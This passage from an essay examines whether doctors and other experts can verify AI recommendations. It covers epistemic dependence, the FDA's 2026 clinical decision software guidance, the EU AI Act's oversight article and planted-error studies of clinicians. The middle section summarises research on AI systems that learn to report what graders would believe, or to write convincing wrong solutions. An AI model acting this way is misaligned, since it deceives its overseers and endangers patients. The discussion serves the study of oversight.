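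A doctor who knows the reasons for a recommendation can also see which value judgements it contains. In another example from Véliz and colleagues, an opaque algorithm recommends chemotherapy. The doctor and the patient can't question the basis of the recommendation, so they can't easily tell whether it gives more weight to a longer life or to less pain. Durán and Jongsma reply that opacity does not cause this problem. They propose that the system list several suitable treatments, that the system or the doctor explain the risks and side effects, and that the patient choose. That would help, but somebody still has to decide which treatments go on the list and in what order, and a patient may not know which treatments were left out.

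Durán and Jongsma also distinguish having good grounds for a belief from being right to act on it. If an algorithm reliably detects an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby, one doctor might give antibiotics at once while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors accept the prediction and put safety first. A reliable prediction therefore doesn't determine the treatment, however well the doctor understands the algorithm.

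Experts could rely on very little, though, if they always had to assess the reasons for themselves, as John Hardwig pointed out in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He described a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or checked every part of it. Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think that someone else does. It may even be less rational for a layperson to insist on her own judgement than to rely on an expert's.

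The comparison with AI systems fails at Hardwig's condition. A physicist who trusts a colleague's measurement assumes that the colleague made it and is reporting it honestly. In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig stressed how much depends on the colleague's character. A language model's stated reasons give no such assurance, because they may not reflect how it reached its answer. A reliabilist would reply that accuracy is enough, whatever the source's character. But then Hardwig's argument gives no additional support for relying on the system, and the doctor must again rely on its track record.

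Goldman, whose early work inspired computational reliabilism, later asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, how people qualified to assess expertise rate them (including through credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Laypeople can sometimes assess a track record even in a field they don't understand. For example, someone who can't calculate when the next solar eclipse will happen can still check on the day whether an astronomer's prediction was right.

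A layperson often can't tell whether an argument's premises are true, so she has to judge by indirect signs, such as which expert answers the other's objections. Goldman regarded this sign as inconclusive, and it is even less reliable with a language model, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection. A domain expert can test the premises herself. A pharmacist, for example, can recalculate a clearance value instead of judging how confidently the model presents it. Outside her own specialism, however, the expert may have to judge much as a layperson does.

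Agreement among experts counts as evidence only to the extent that they don't repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose a doctor thinks a chatbot's answer has a 90% chance of being right and asks a second chatbot. If the second agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, agreement raises the probability to almost 99%. But two models trained on similar text may share errors. If the second still agrees with 90% of the first's right answers but also with 80% of its wrong ones, agreement raises the probability only to 91%. Goldman made the same point about a guru's followers, whose agreement adds nothing if they would believe whatever he said.

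Reasons are also not always necessary for verification. Durán and Jongsma note that a doctor can often verify the output of a skin-cancer classifier although she can't say how the algorithm reached it. If she sends a tissue sample to a pathologist, the result can show that the classifier was wrong. Plausible reasons are not sufficient either, as the dose calculated without the factor of 0.85 showed. Reasons are useful when they direct the expert to something she can test. Experiments are needed to find out whether they improve her decisions in practice. Véliz and colleagues also leave this open, and only wonder whether transparency would protect doctors against trusting algorithms too much.

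### The demand for an open process

Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity in his work on computer simulations, including *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible to know them all. A simulation with ten billion simple steps is essentially opaque to humans because nobody lives long enough to go through them.

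Durán and Jongsma cite Burrell's distinction between opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by users' lack of technical training, and by the scale and nature of machine learning. Publishing the code would address secrecy, and teaching users would address the lack of training, but a doctor still couldn't follow billions of operations on numbers that have no medical meaning.

Humphreys described this predicament but did not conclude that people should give up opaque methods. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, came much closer to that conclusion for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that an explanation produced by a second model can't be completely accurate, because if it matched the original in every case, people could use it instead. If it matches in 90% of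 cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones. She agrees with Durán and Jongsma on this point.

But Rudin's remedy avoids their regress, because she recommends models simple enough for a person to follow without a second program. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use. A judge can see that the rules leave out the circumstances of the present offence and can consider those separately, but can't tell what a secret score already includes. Readable rules therefore help with unusual cases, where a track record is the least reliable guide.

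A readable rule can still be wrong. A transparent dosing program could apply apixaban's thresholds for age and weight to dabigatran, and an expert would find the error by comparing it with the label. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that simple models could do what people want from medical AI. Rudin answers this kind of objection by arguing that simple models often perform as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age and number of offences. Her argument applies less well to language models, because nobody has a readable set of rules that can draft a discharge letter or answer any question about a contract. It does suggest that a hospital should calculate clearance with ordinary software that uses the published formula rather than with a language model.

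### Systems that report what the checker would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, gives a different reason for wanting to see inside a model. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. To predict well, it may need to represent what is happening in the vault, including things the cameras don't show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage will look normal, but the model may contain the information that the diamond is gone.

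To get at this information, the owners train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it for matching human labellers' answers. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One translates what the model represents about the vault into plain language. The other reports what a person watching the footage would believe. They give identical answers whenever the labellers are right. When the footage misleads the labellers, the first reporter answers that the diamond has gone, and its answer is counted as a mistake.

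A track record can mislead when the graders make mistakes. Suppose medical experts grade answers to 1,000 questions but are mistaken about the correct answer to 20 of them. A system that is always correct would score 98%, while one that always gives the answer the graders believe would score 100% despite being wrong 20 times. A hospital that chose by score would buy the less accurate system. Asking the systems for reasons doesn't solve the problem, since the second system would also give the reasons the graders find convincing.

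This argument describes what could happen under certain assumptions, but it doesn't show that existing systems work this way. Christiano and colleagues looked for worst cases by proposing one training method after another and trying to think of a situation in which each would still produce the wrong reporter. They considered the problem open rather than insoluble. In a related OpenAI experiment with provers and verifiers, the model rewarded for convincing wrong solutions learned to write them.

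The argument also applies only when a wrong answer can fool the checker. Freivalds' test catches a wrong matrix product whatever information the system has about the person checking it, and a biopsy result doesn't depend on what the graders expected. An expert who has checks like these doesn't need to know what the model represents. For answers without such checks, evidence from inside the model could reveal an error that neither the grades nor the reasons would show. A later section describes studies of models that reached right answers for the wrong reasons, which bear on whether researchers can obtain such evidence.

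### Criterion 4 in the FDA's guidance

Regulators have had to choose between these views. The US Congress did so in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines, and support or advise health professionals, not patients. Under criterion 4, it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat an individual patient.

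The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the user:

- the intended use, the intended user and the patients for whom the software is suitable
- the information the software needs about a patient, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
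- relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything unknown, such as missing or unexpected values

Developers must also identify the sources behind a recommendation, such as a clinical guideline with its date or version. The FDA wants this information "regardless of the complexity of the software" and even if the software is proprietary.

This list combines two of the philosophical positions. The clinical studies are the kind of evidence a reliabilist asks for, and the FDA wants enough detail for the doctor to judge whether the results apply to her own patients. The sources and patient facts amount to a domain explanation. The list does not require mechanistic understanding, since a summary of the method can just state that the software uses machine learning. The FDA does consider it helpful for the doctor to see how the logic applied to her patient. But its example is matching the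 patient's data to the criteria in a guideline, which she can do without knowing about the model's parameters.

The FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. One program recommends a ranked list of cancer drugs from a database of clinical studies. It qualifies because the doctor receives the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, and a note of which studies best match her patient. Another program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way and may be just as accurate, but it fails because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies.

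A third program suggests what to do after a mammogram (a breast X-ray). Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and disclosed its overall performance. That is not enough for the exemption, partly because the doctor can't see which information the program used from the patient's record or whether the developers kept the test data separate from the training data. The FDA also objects that the doctor can't learn the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". Because "influenced" implies causation, this part of the guidance comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. Developers can read the variables off a simple scoring formula. If a language model lists the factors behind its advice, the doctor can test whether those factors support the advice, but not whether they produced it.

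At the FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* in March 2026, an official said in response to a question that software using a language model may meet criterion 4 if it gives the professional enough information to review the basis of its recommendations. He didn't address whether the stated basis has to be the one the software actually used.

The dabigatran recommendation would do fairly well under these rules. To let the pharmacist review it, the software would show the age, weight and creatinine it used and cite the current label. It should also indicate if it had no list of the woman's other medicines, which would remind the pharmacist to look for dronedarone. Recommending a single dose strictly fails a different criterion, because the FDA interprets the law as covering software that offers options rather than a directive. But the agency does not intend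 to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

### Automation bias and time pressure under criterion 4

The FDA says automation bias causes errors of both commission and omission, and that it grows in urgent situations because the user has no time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore can't meet criterion 4, however much it discloses. Sepsis alarms and programs that predict a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours remain medical devices. At the briefing, officials added that 24 hours is not a fixed limit and that acute care doesn't automatically rule out the exemption. The software can qualify only if the professional has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

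The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 paper written for an aerospace conference. That paper is weak evidence for a rule about hospitals. The 2017 prescribing experiment does show automation bias in a medical task, but its relevant results concern wrong and missing alerts, not urgency. The FDA's narrower point holds even without psychological evidence, because people cannot review reasons they have no time to read.

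Criterion 4 is about what the software is for, and it doesn't require proof that doctors who receive the information catch more errors. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need to test usability, and it may ask for evidence if it has doubts. At the briefing, however, officials had no specific advice on what test would be adequate. A program could therefore qualify without anyone having measured how often its users catch errors.

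Software that fails the criterion is still legal, but it remains a medical device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective, in some cases before it goes on sale. American law therefore allows opaque software to be sold on something like the reliabilist's evidence, with the regulator as the judge. A product is exempt from that scrutiny only if the doctor can do some of the judging herself.

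### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act approaches the matter from the other direction, by adding duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

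- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, using the tools and methods available
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

No item on this list gives the overseer a way to review the basis of a particular answer. She has to understand what the system can and can't do, which is less than understanding its mechanism, and interpret its output, which is less than verifying it. A pharmacist could know that a chatbot makes more mistakes with kidney patients, read its recommendation correctly, have full authority to reject it, and still be unable to tell whether the recommended dose is right. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in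 AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that other articles of the Act cover accuracy, robustness, transparency and record keeping. Article 14 is aimed especially at the risks that remain despite those requirements.

The Act comes closest to requiring verification in its rules for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

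The two legal systems also treat automation bias differently. The FDA uses it as a reason to refuse an exemption to software for urgent decisions. The AI Act allows such software but requires providers to enable awareness of the bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). An on-screen warning might satisfy that requirement. But a doctor who knows about automation bias can still miss a wrong dose, so awareness is a weaker safeguard than enough time and a source to check the answer against.

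None of these duties applies yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Standalone systems include certain uses in education, employment and law enforcement.

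Medical devices belong to the later group, and their position could change again. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting them from all but a few provisions of the Act. Parliament and the Council announced a narrower compromise in May 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a mechanism that would limit the Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones. For now, AI medical devices fall under both laws, and under device law, only the purpose that the manufacturer declares counts (Manis, *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale*, 2026).

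## Experiments with known errors: how many do experts catch?

Researchers have started to measure how often experts catch an AI system's mistakes, a measurement the FDA's criterion 4 does not require. Most of the experiments are simulations, and most are in medicine. In several, experts with relevant training caught fewer than half of the wrong outputs. In others, experts worked well with an AI system, but usually because the system was seldom wrong.

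### Why researchers plant errors

We can't tell from ordinary work what share of errors an expert catches, because the ones she misses haven't been noticed yet. If a pharmacist approves 1,000 recommendations and 1% are wrong, a second expert would have to recheck all 1,000 to find about ten errors, and he might miss some of the same ones.

Planted errors avoid this problem because the researcher knows where they are and the reviewers don't. The researcher also controls the size of each error. Two doctors can be shown the same case, one with correct advice and the other with wrong advice, so the difficulty of the case can't explain a difference in their answers. These experiments use old records or invented cases because a wrong dose could hurt a patient.

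The method works only if the planted error is an error. Where experts disagree, a changed answer may be defensible, and a reviewer who accepts it has not missed an error. Reviewers also need access to whatever would expose the error. Otherwise, a low catch rate is weak evidence of how well they check.

### Teachers reviewing ratings of teaching videos

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate. EduPanel is a system built on Google's Gemini model that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and whether the vocabulary suits the intended learner, and gives reasons for each rating. Twelve reviewers from universities in Taiwan, all with at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience, checked its ratings of 12 videos on ten criteria.

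The reviewers first rated every video themselves. In a second round they saw the AI's rating and reasons, marked their agreement on a five-point scale, and could change their own rating. The instructions warned them that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its ratings, but did not mention that Dong and colleagues had replaced some ratings with others at least two points away. The researchers discarded planted errors that a viewer could not recognise from the video itself, or on which the experts had no clear consensus. Of the 26 that remained, 17 were too harsh and 9 too generous.

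If an agreement score of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the reviewers flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the 80 correct ratings. They flagged 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Four points, a 1 in place of a 5 or the reverse, is the largest error possible on this scale.

These rates depend on the cutoff the researchers chose for counting an error as caught, because a reviewer who gives a middling 3 may have noticed something. A measure that needs no cutoff also suggests that reviewers could tell wrong ratings from right ones, but not reliably. In random pairs of one planted error and one correct rating, the planted error had the lower agreement score 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

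They also rarely acted on what they noticed, changing their own rating in 21% of the 312 judgements about planted errors and 17% of the 960 judgements about correct ratings. Keeping their rating was often the right response to a planted error, since a reviewer who rejects the AI's rating has no reason to change the one she gave before seeing it. Only 17% of the changes they made for planted errors moved towards the planted value, which is about 11 of the 312 judgements. The reviewers therefore missed most of the errors without adopting them, probably because they had already committed to a rating. But if a school stored only the final scores, it would have no record of its reviewers' doubts about the AI.

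The study's 312 judgements concern only 26 different errors in 12 videos. The reviewers were not specialists in all four subjects, and they often disagreed with each other. Their first-round ratings scored 0.38 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. A single researcher decided which ratings were correct after reading the AI's comments, which may have biased the standard towards the AI. Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with four kinds of average of the reviewers' first-round ratings as the standard, and the 77% barely changed. This partly answers the objection, but the averages come from the same people whose checking the study was meant to measure.

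### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the best-known medical experiment of this kind, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious the findings on mammograms were, using the standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the design.

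| Readers | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. Experience made a large difference when it was wrong, but even the very experienced readers gave a wrong rating more than half the time. The last column gives minimum catch rates, because a reader could have rejected the suggestion and then chosen another wrong category.

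Comparing right and wrong suggestions doesn't show how the same readers would have done alone. Some of the gap may be there because the right suggestions helped them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that in a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below what participants achieved without advice, while correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely. In the 2017 prescribing experiment, participants likewise made more errors with incorrect alerts than with no alerts.

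The mammography result is three years old, but it depends little on how good AI systems were at the time, because the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. The result is about how readers respond to wrong suggestions, and a better model would only make those suggestions rarer.

Language models produce whole texts, where an error is one phrase among many. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch such errors in AI-drafted replies to messages that patients send through a hospital website. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers then checked whether the errors were gone.

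Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edit. Since more doctors than that left the errors in, some must have reworded a draft and still missed the mistake, so an edited reply is weak evidence that somebody checked its content. Afterwards, 75% of the doctors said they found the drafts safe.

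The simulation may exaggerate how readily doctors use such drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In the pilot projects in working hospital systems, clinicians initially used only about 12% to 20% of the drafts, and in one pilot they sent just 2.6% with little or no editing. A doctor who discards a draft cannot pass on its errors. But clinicians may have discarded drafts because of their tone or length, and rejecting drafts for those reasons would not stop a well-written one with a wrong fact in it.

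In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered a randomized trial to measure how far doctors over-rely on ChatGPT-4o when they make diagnoses. The trial report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared doctors who received deliberately wrong recommendations with others who received error-free ones. All of them had training in AI, and using the model was voluntary. Wrong advice still misled them, according to Sánchez. Knowing in general how models fail does not tell a doctor which answer is wrong. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the training may have reduced the harm by some unknown amount, but it clearly didn't remove it.

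### Studies in which experts did well with AI

Experts look better in studies where the AI system makes its own mistakes. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Nine general cardiologists used patient records to assess 107 people with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist made an assessment with AMIE and another made one without it. Specialists then judged the assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of the others.

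These cardiologists could check AMIE's answers because they had the original heart traces and scans as well as the written reports, and they could question the system. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality in the heart muscle that wasn't in the imaging report, then withdrew the claim when a cardiologist asked about it. In another, AMIE concluded that one of two conflicting measurements of heart function must be wrong. The patient's chart showed that both were right, because a treatment had improved the patient's heart function between the two tests.

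In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported a hallucination (invented information) that was likely to matter clinically. That figure covers only the hallucinations they noticed. O'Sullivan and colleagues planted no errors and did not count how many of AMIE's own errors the cardiologists overlooked, so the trial does not measure what share they caught. General cardiologists made fewer serious errors with AMIE than without it, but this could happen even if they were poor at spotting its mistakes, as long as it made few.

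In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases from tissue slides, once with an AI prediction and once without, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 91.7% with the prediction and 83.2% without. In only 12 of the 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%), a pathologist adopted a wrong prediction for a case they diagnosed correctly without the AI.

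The 0.2% understates how often pathologists follow bad advice, because the system was wrong in only 120 readings, or 2.3%. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the system's error in 93 of those 120 and was correct in only 26, so the pathologists caught 22% of the errors, about the same as the inexperienced readers in the mammography experiment. In most of the 93, the pathologist had already made the wrong diagnosis without AI, so the system confirmed a mistake more often than it caused one. But pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis in 12 readings and kept one in at most 26. The resistance rate, the share of initially correct reviewers who kept their answer despite wrong advice, was therefore at most 26 out of 38, or 68%.

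A similar caution applies to the other pathology study. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. The experts first worked unaided and, two weeks later, assessed the same images with predictions from a working AI system. Its predictions were highly accurate for about half of the images and substantially off for many of the others. On average, the experts' estimates were more accurate with its help.

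Laboratories need to know whether the percentage is above or below 25%, because one common genetic test requires at least that much tumour. The researchers counted automation bias when an expert was on the right side of this line alone and moved to the wrong side with the AI. That happened in 38 of 560 assisted readings, the 7% they report. The 560 include every reading in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If it had put, say, 5 of the 20 images on the wrong side of the line, it would have been wrong in 140 readings, and the 38 would be 27% of those. Experts also moved from the wrong side to the right one on the AI's advice in 29 readings. The advice improved the average estimate, but the switches it led to across the 25% line did slightly more harm than good. Some of the 38 may also be ordinary inconsistency, because experts who estimate the same image twice don't always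 give the same number.

### What a catch rate is worth at different error rates

The lung trial had a low catch rate and little harm because there were few errors to catch. The formula in the first section gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong, based on the error rate e, the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate f. The same three numbers determine how many of the reviewer's flags are justified. She flags wrong outputs amounting to ec of the total and right ones amounting to (1 − e)f, so the justified share is

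ec / [ec + (1 − e)f]

With the rates from the EduPanel study, c = 0.44 and f = 0.10, the two formulas give:

| Error rate before review | Wrong answers among those accepted | Flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 65% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 4% |

In the middle row, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The reviewer flags 44 of these, along with 90 correct answers. She accepts the other 866, of which 56 are wrong. Her review lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.5% among the answers she accepts, but two out of three of her objections are mistaken.

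In the last row, the reviewer flags about 103 of 1,000 answers and catches four of the ten errors. Someone has to investigate each flag, and nearly all of them are false alarms. A reviewer in that position could easily stop taking her own doubts seriously, which would lower her catch rate further.

When a reviewer accepts an answer, the odds that it is wrong are multiplied by (1 − c)/(1 − f), where c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate, whatever the error rate was before. Here that factor is 0.56/0.90, or 0.62. To reduce the error rate from 10% to 1% among accepted answers with the same false-alarm rate, a reviewer would need a catch rate of about 92%, twice what the teachers achieved. With a second reviewer who has the same rates, the error rate would fall from 10% to about 4% among answers both accept, provided she doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first.

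The formula covers only the answers the reviewer accepts. Whether the flagged answers end up correct depends on how well she resolves them. If she flags a right answer by mistake and replaces it with a wrong one, review adds an error.

In the lung trial this happened often. If we count every final diagnosis that differed from the AI's prediction as a rejection, the pathologists rejected 27 of the 120 wrong predictions. The accuracy that Guo and colleagues report implies that the pathologists also rejected roughly 350 of the 5,144 right ones, so only about 7% of their rejections were justified. Of the predictions they accepted, 1.9% were wrong, compared with 2.3% of all predictions. The system alone was right in 97.7% of readings and the pathologists with its help in 91.7%, so on these slides they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every prediction.

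Hospitals still have reason to keep reviewing. The trial took place at one hospital, which had also supplied slides for training the system, and the system may do worse elsewhere. When the same researchers tested it on consecutive patients, it did clearly worse than in earlier tests on one task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Someone has to compare its output with reality to notice such a decline, but checking a sample of cases thoroughly might reveal it better than looking quickly at each one.

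### Why catch rates differ

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | How reviewers dealt with them |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching videos (Dong and colleagues) | 26 of 106 ratings analysed, planted | Flagged 44% |
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 12 of 40, planted | Gave the correct rating in 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Patient messages (Biro and colleagues) | 4 of 18, planted | 25% to 35% of doctors dealt with the errors adequately |
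| Lung tissue (Guo and colleagues) | 120 of 5,264 readings, the system's own | Gave the correct diagnosis in 22% |

The rows use different measures, so small differences between them aren't meaningful. Still, the error rate varies more than tenfold while the last column stays between about 20% and 46%. The error rate explains why harm was rare in the lung trial, but not how well reviewers catch errors.

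How hard an error is to check probably explains more. A pharmacist can recalculate a clearance value and expose a mistake within a minute, but a radiologist who doubts a suggested rating can only look at the image again and make the judgement that the suggestion was supposed to help with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to confirm independently. Long texts are harder still to check. In an experiment described in a later section, PhD-level specialists judged research reports with only 60.8% accuracy.

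Notes that speech-recognition software produces from a doctor's dictation are among the easier outputs to check. *For the record*, a review of such tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost 90% if both figures count the same thing. Someone who dictated a note remembers what she meant to say, which gives her an independent check on the text. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, as they were for the pharmacist who had to think of dronedarone without a prompt.

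Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer may also help. The teachers had already given their own ratings and seldom moved towards a planted error, whereas the doctors who reviewed patient messages started from a finished draft. This comparison is only suggestive, because none of these studies randomly assigned the order and they differ in many other ways. Experts who have already formed their own answer can also still be swayed. The tumour-cell experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, yet in their final estimates they gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own first one (0.44 against 0.55).

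Time pressure had a mixed effect in the same experiment, which used a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Experts moved from right to wrong on the AI's advice equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 readings each. But with the countdown, their errors in those readings averaged 28 percentage points from the truth instead of 19, and they gave the AI's number slightly more weight. This modestly supports the FDA's view that urgency makes automation bias worse, and it is stronger evidence than the aerospace paper the agency cited. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in a laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown.

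More experienced experts relied less on the AI in both the mammography and the tumour-cell experiments, but they still missed many errors. Junior pathologists in the lung trial gained more from the AI than senior ones, improving by 12.5 percentage points compared with 4.4. The people who benefit most from a good system may therefore be the least able to notice when it fails.

### How natural errors differ from planted ones

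The rate at which experts catch planted errors applies to a working system only if that system's own errors are about as easy to notice. There are several reasons to doubt that they are, some suggesting that the system's errors are harder to notice and others that they are easier.

In the experiments above, between a fifth and a third of the outputs contained planted errors. Real systems can make far fewer errors, as the lung trial shows, although Hu and colleagues describe a study of cancer patients' messages in which about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Reviewers who meet several errors in an hour may become suspicious and look harder than someone who has just seen 200 correct drafts in a row, so the experiments may overstate how well people catch errors in routine work.

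Researchers also choose errors that can be found. Dong and colleagues excluded any that required knowledge from outside the video, but one video contained an error of this kind that they hadn't planted. The narrator said that DNA is copied in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it is copied before the division starts. In their first-round ratings, all 12 reviewers accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that he or she lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI caught the error, but if it had made the same mistake itself, these reviewers would probably have accepted it.

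The planted ratings were also at least two points off, and reviewers caught smaller errors less often. Six of the AI's unaltered ratings were more than one point from the standard, and the researchers left these natural errors out of the analysis of what reviewers caught.

The most important difference may be that a model's own errors tend to fall on hard cases, which may also be hard for people. A researcher can plant an error in an easy case, where a competent reviewer would know the answer without help. In the lung trial, the pathologists working alone were wrong in about 17% of all readings, but they were wrong in at least 81 of the 120 readings (68%) where the system was also wrong.

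Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found something similar with rare blood diseases. Twenty-eight physicians diagnosed five cases each, first alone and then with a language model's list of the ten most likely diseases. Less experienced physicians improved overall, but when the right disease was missing from the list, their accuracy often failed to improve or even fell. A physician would notice the omission only if they already suspected the disease.

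Other natural errors may be easier to catch than planted ones. A model may contradict itself or, as AMIE sometimes did, recommend a test that the patient's record shows was already done. A researcher who writes a subtle error by hand avoids such clues.

Researchers can measure the catch rate for natural errors by collecting a system's own outputs and independently establishing which are wrong. This takes many cases if the system is rarely wrong. All eight pathologists in the lung trial read every case, so its 120 wrong readings came from only about 15 of the 658 cases. When developers replace the model, the new one may also make different kinds of mistakes, for which nobody has measured a catch rate.

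## Experiments on explanations and citations

In most of the experiments with known errors, reviewers missed more than half of the wrong outputs. Showing reviewers the chatbot's reasoning or sources might help them catch more. A chatbot can add either to almost any answer, and a domain expert can check both. To test whether these domain explanations help, researchers have compared experts who received them with experts who received only the answer or no AI advice.

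Higher average accuracy alone doesn't show that experts can verify a system's answers. In the lung trial, accuracy rose although the pathologists caught few of the system's errors. An explanation could also raise accuracy just by making experts more willing to accept answers from an accurate system.

Two rates help show whether an explanation helps experts check answers or just persuades them. The adoption rate is the share of reviewers with a wrong first answer who accept correct AI advice. The resistance rate is the share with a right first answer who keep it despite wrong advice. An explanation that makes every answer more plausible raises the adoption rate and lowers the resistance rate. An explanation that helps experts tell right answers from wrong ones should raise at least one rate without lowering the other.

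### Explanations that let the reader verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer. In its main example, a program reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A user who sees only this answer has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the program also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall.

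Fok and Weld compare the drawn path to a certificate in computer science. The path verifies only one of the two possible answers, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no solution. They also expect a drawn path to help little when the question is which of three exits is nearest. They suggest that the program should then draw the shortest path to each exit. But the user would have to trust that each path is the shortest, which is as hard to check as the delivery company's route.

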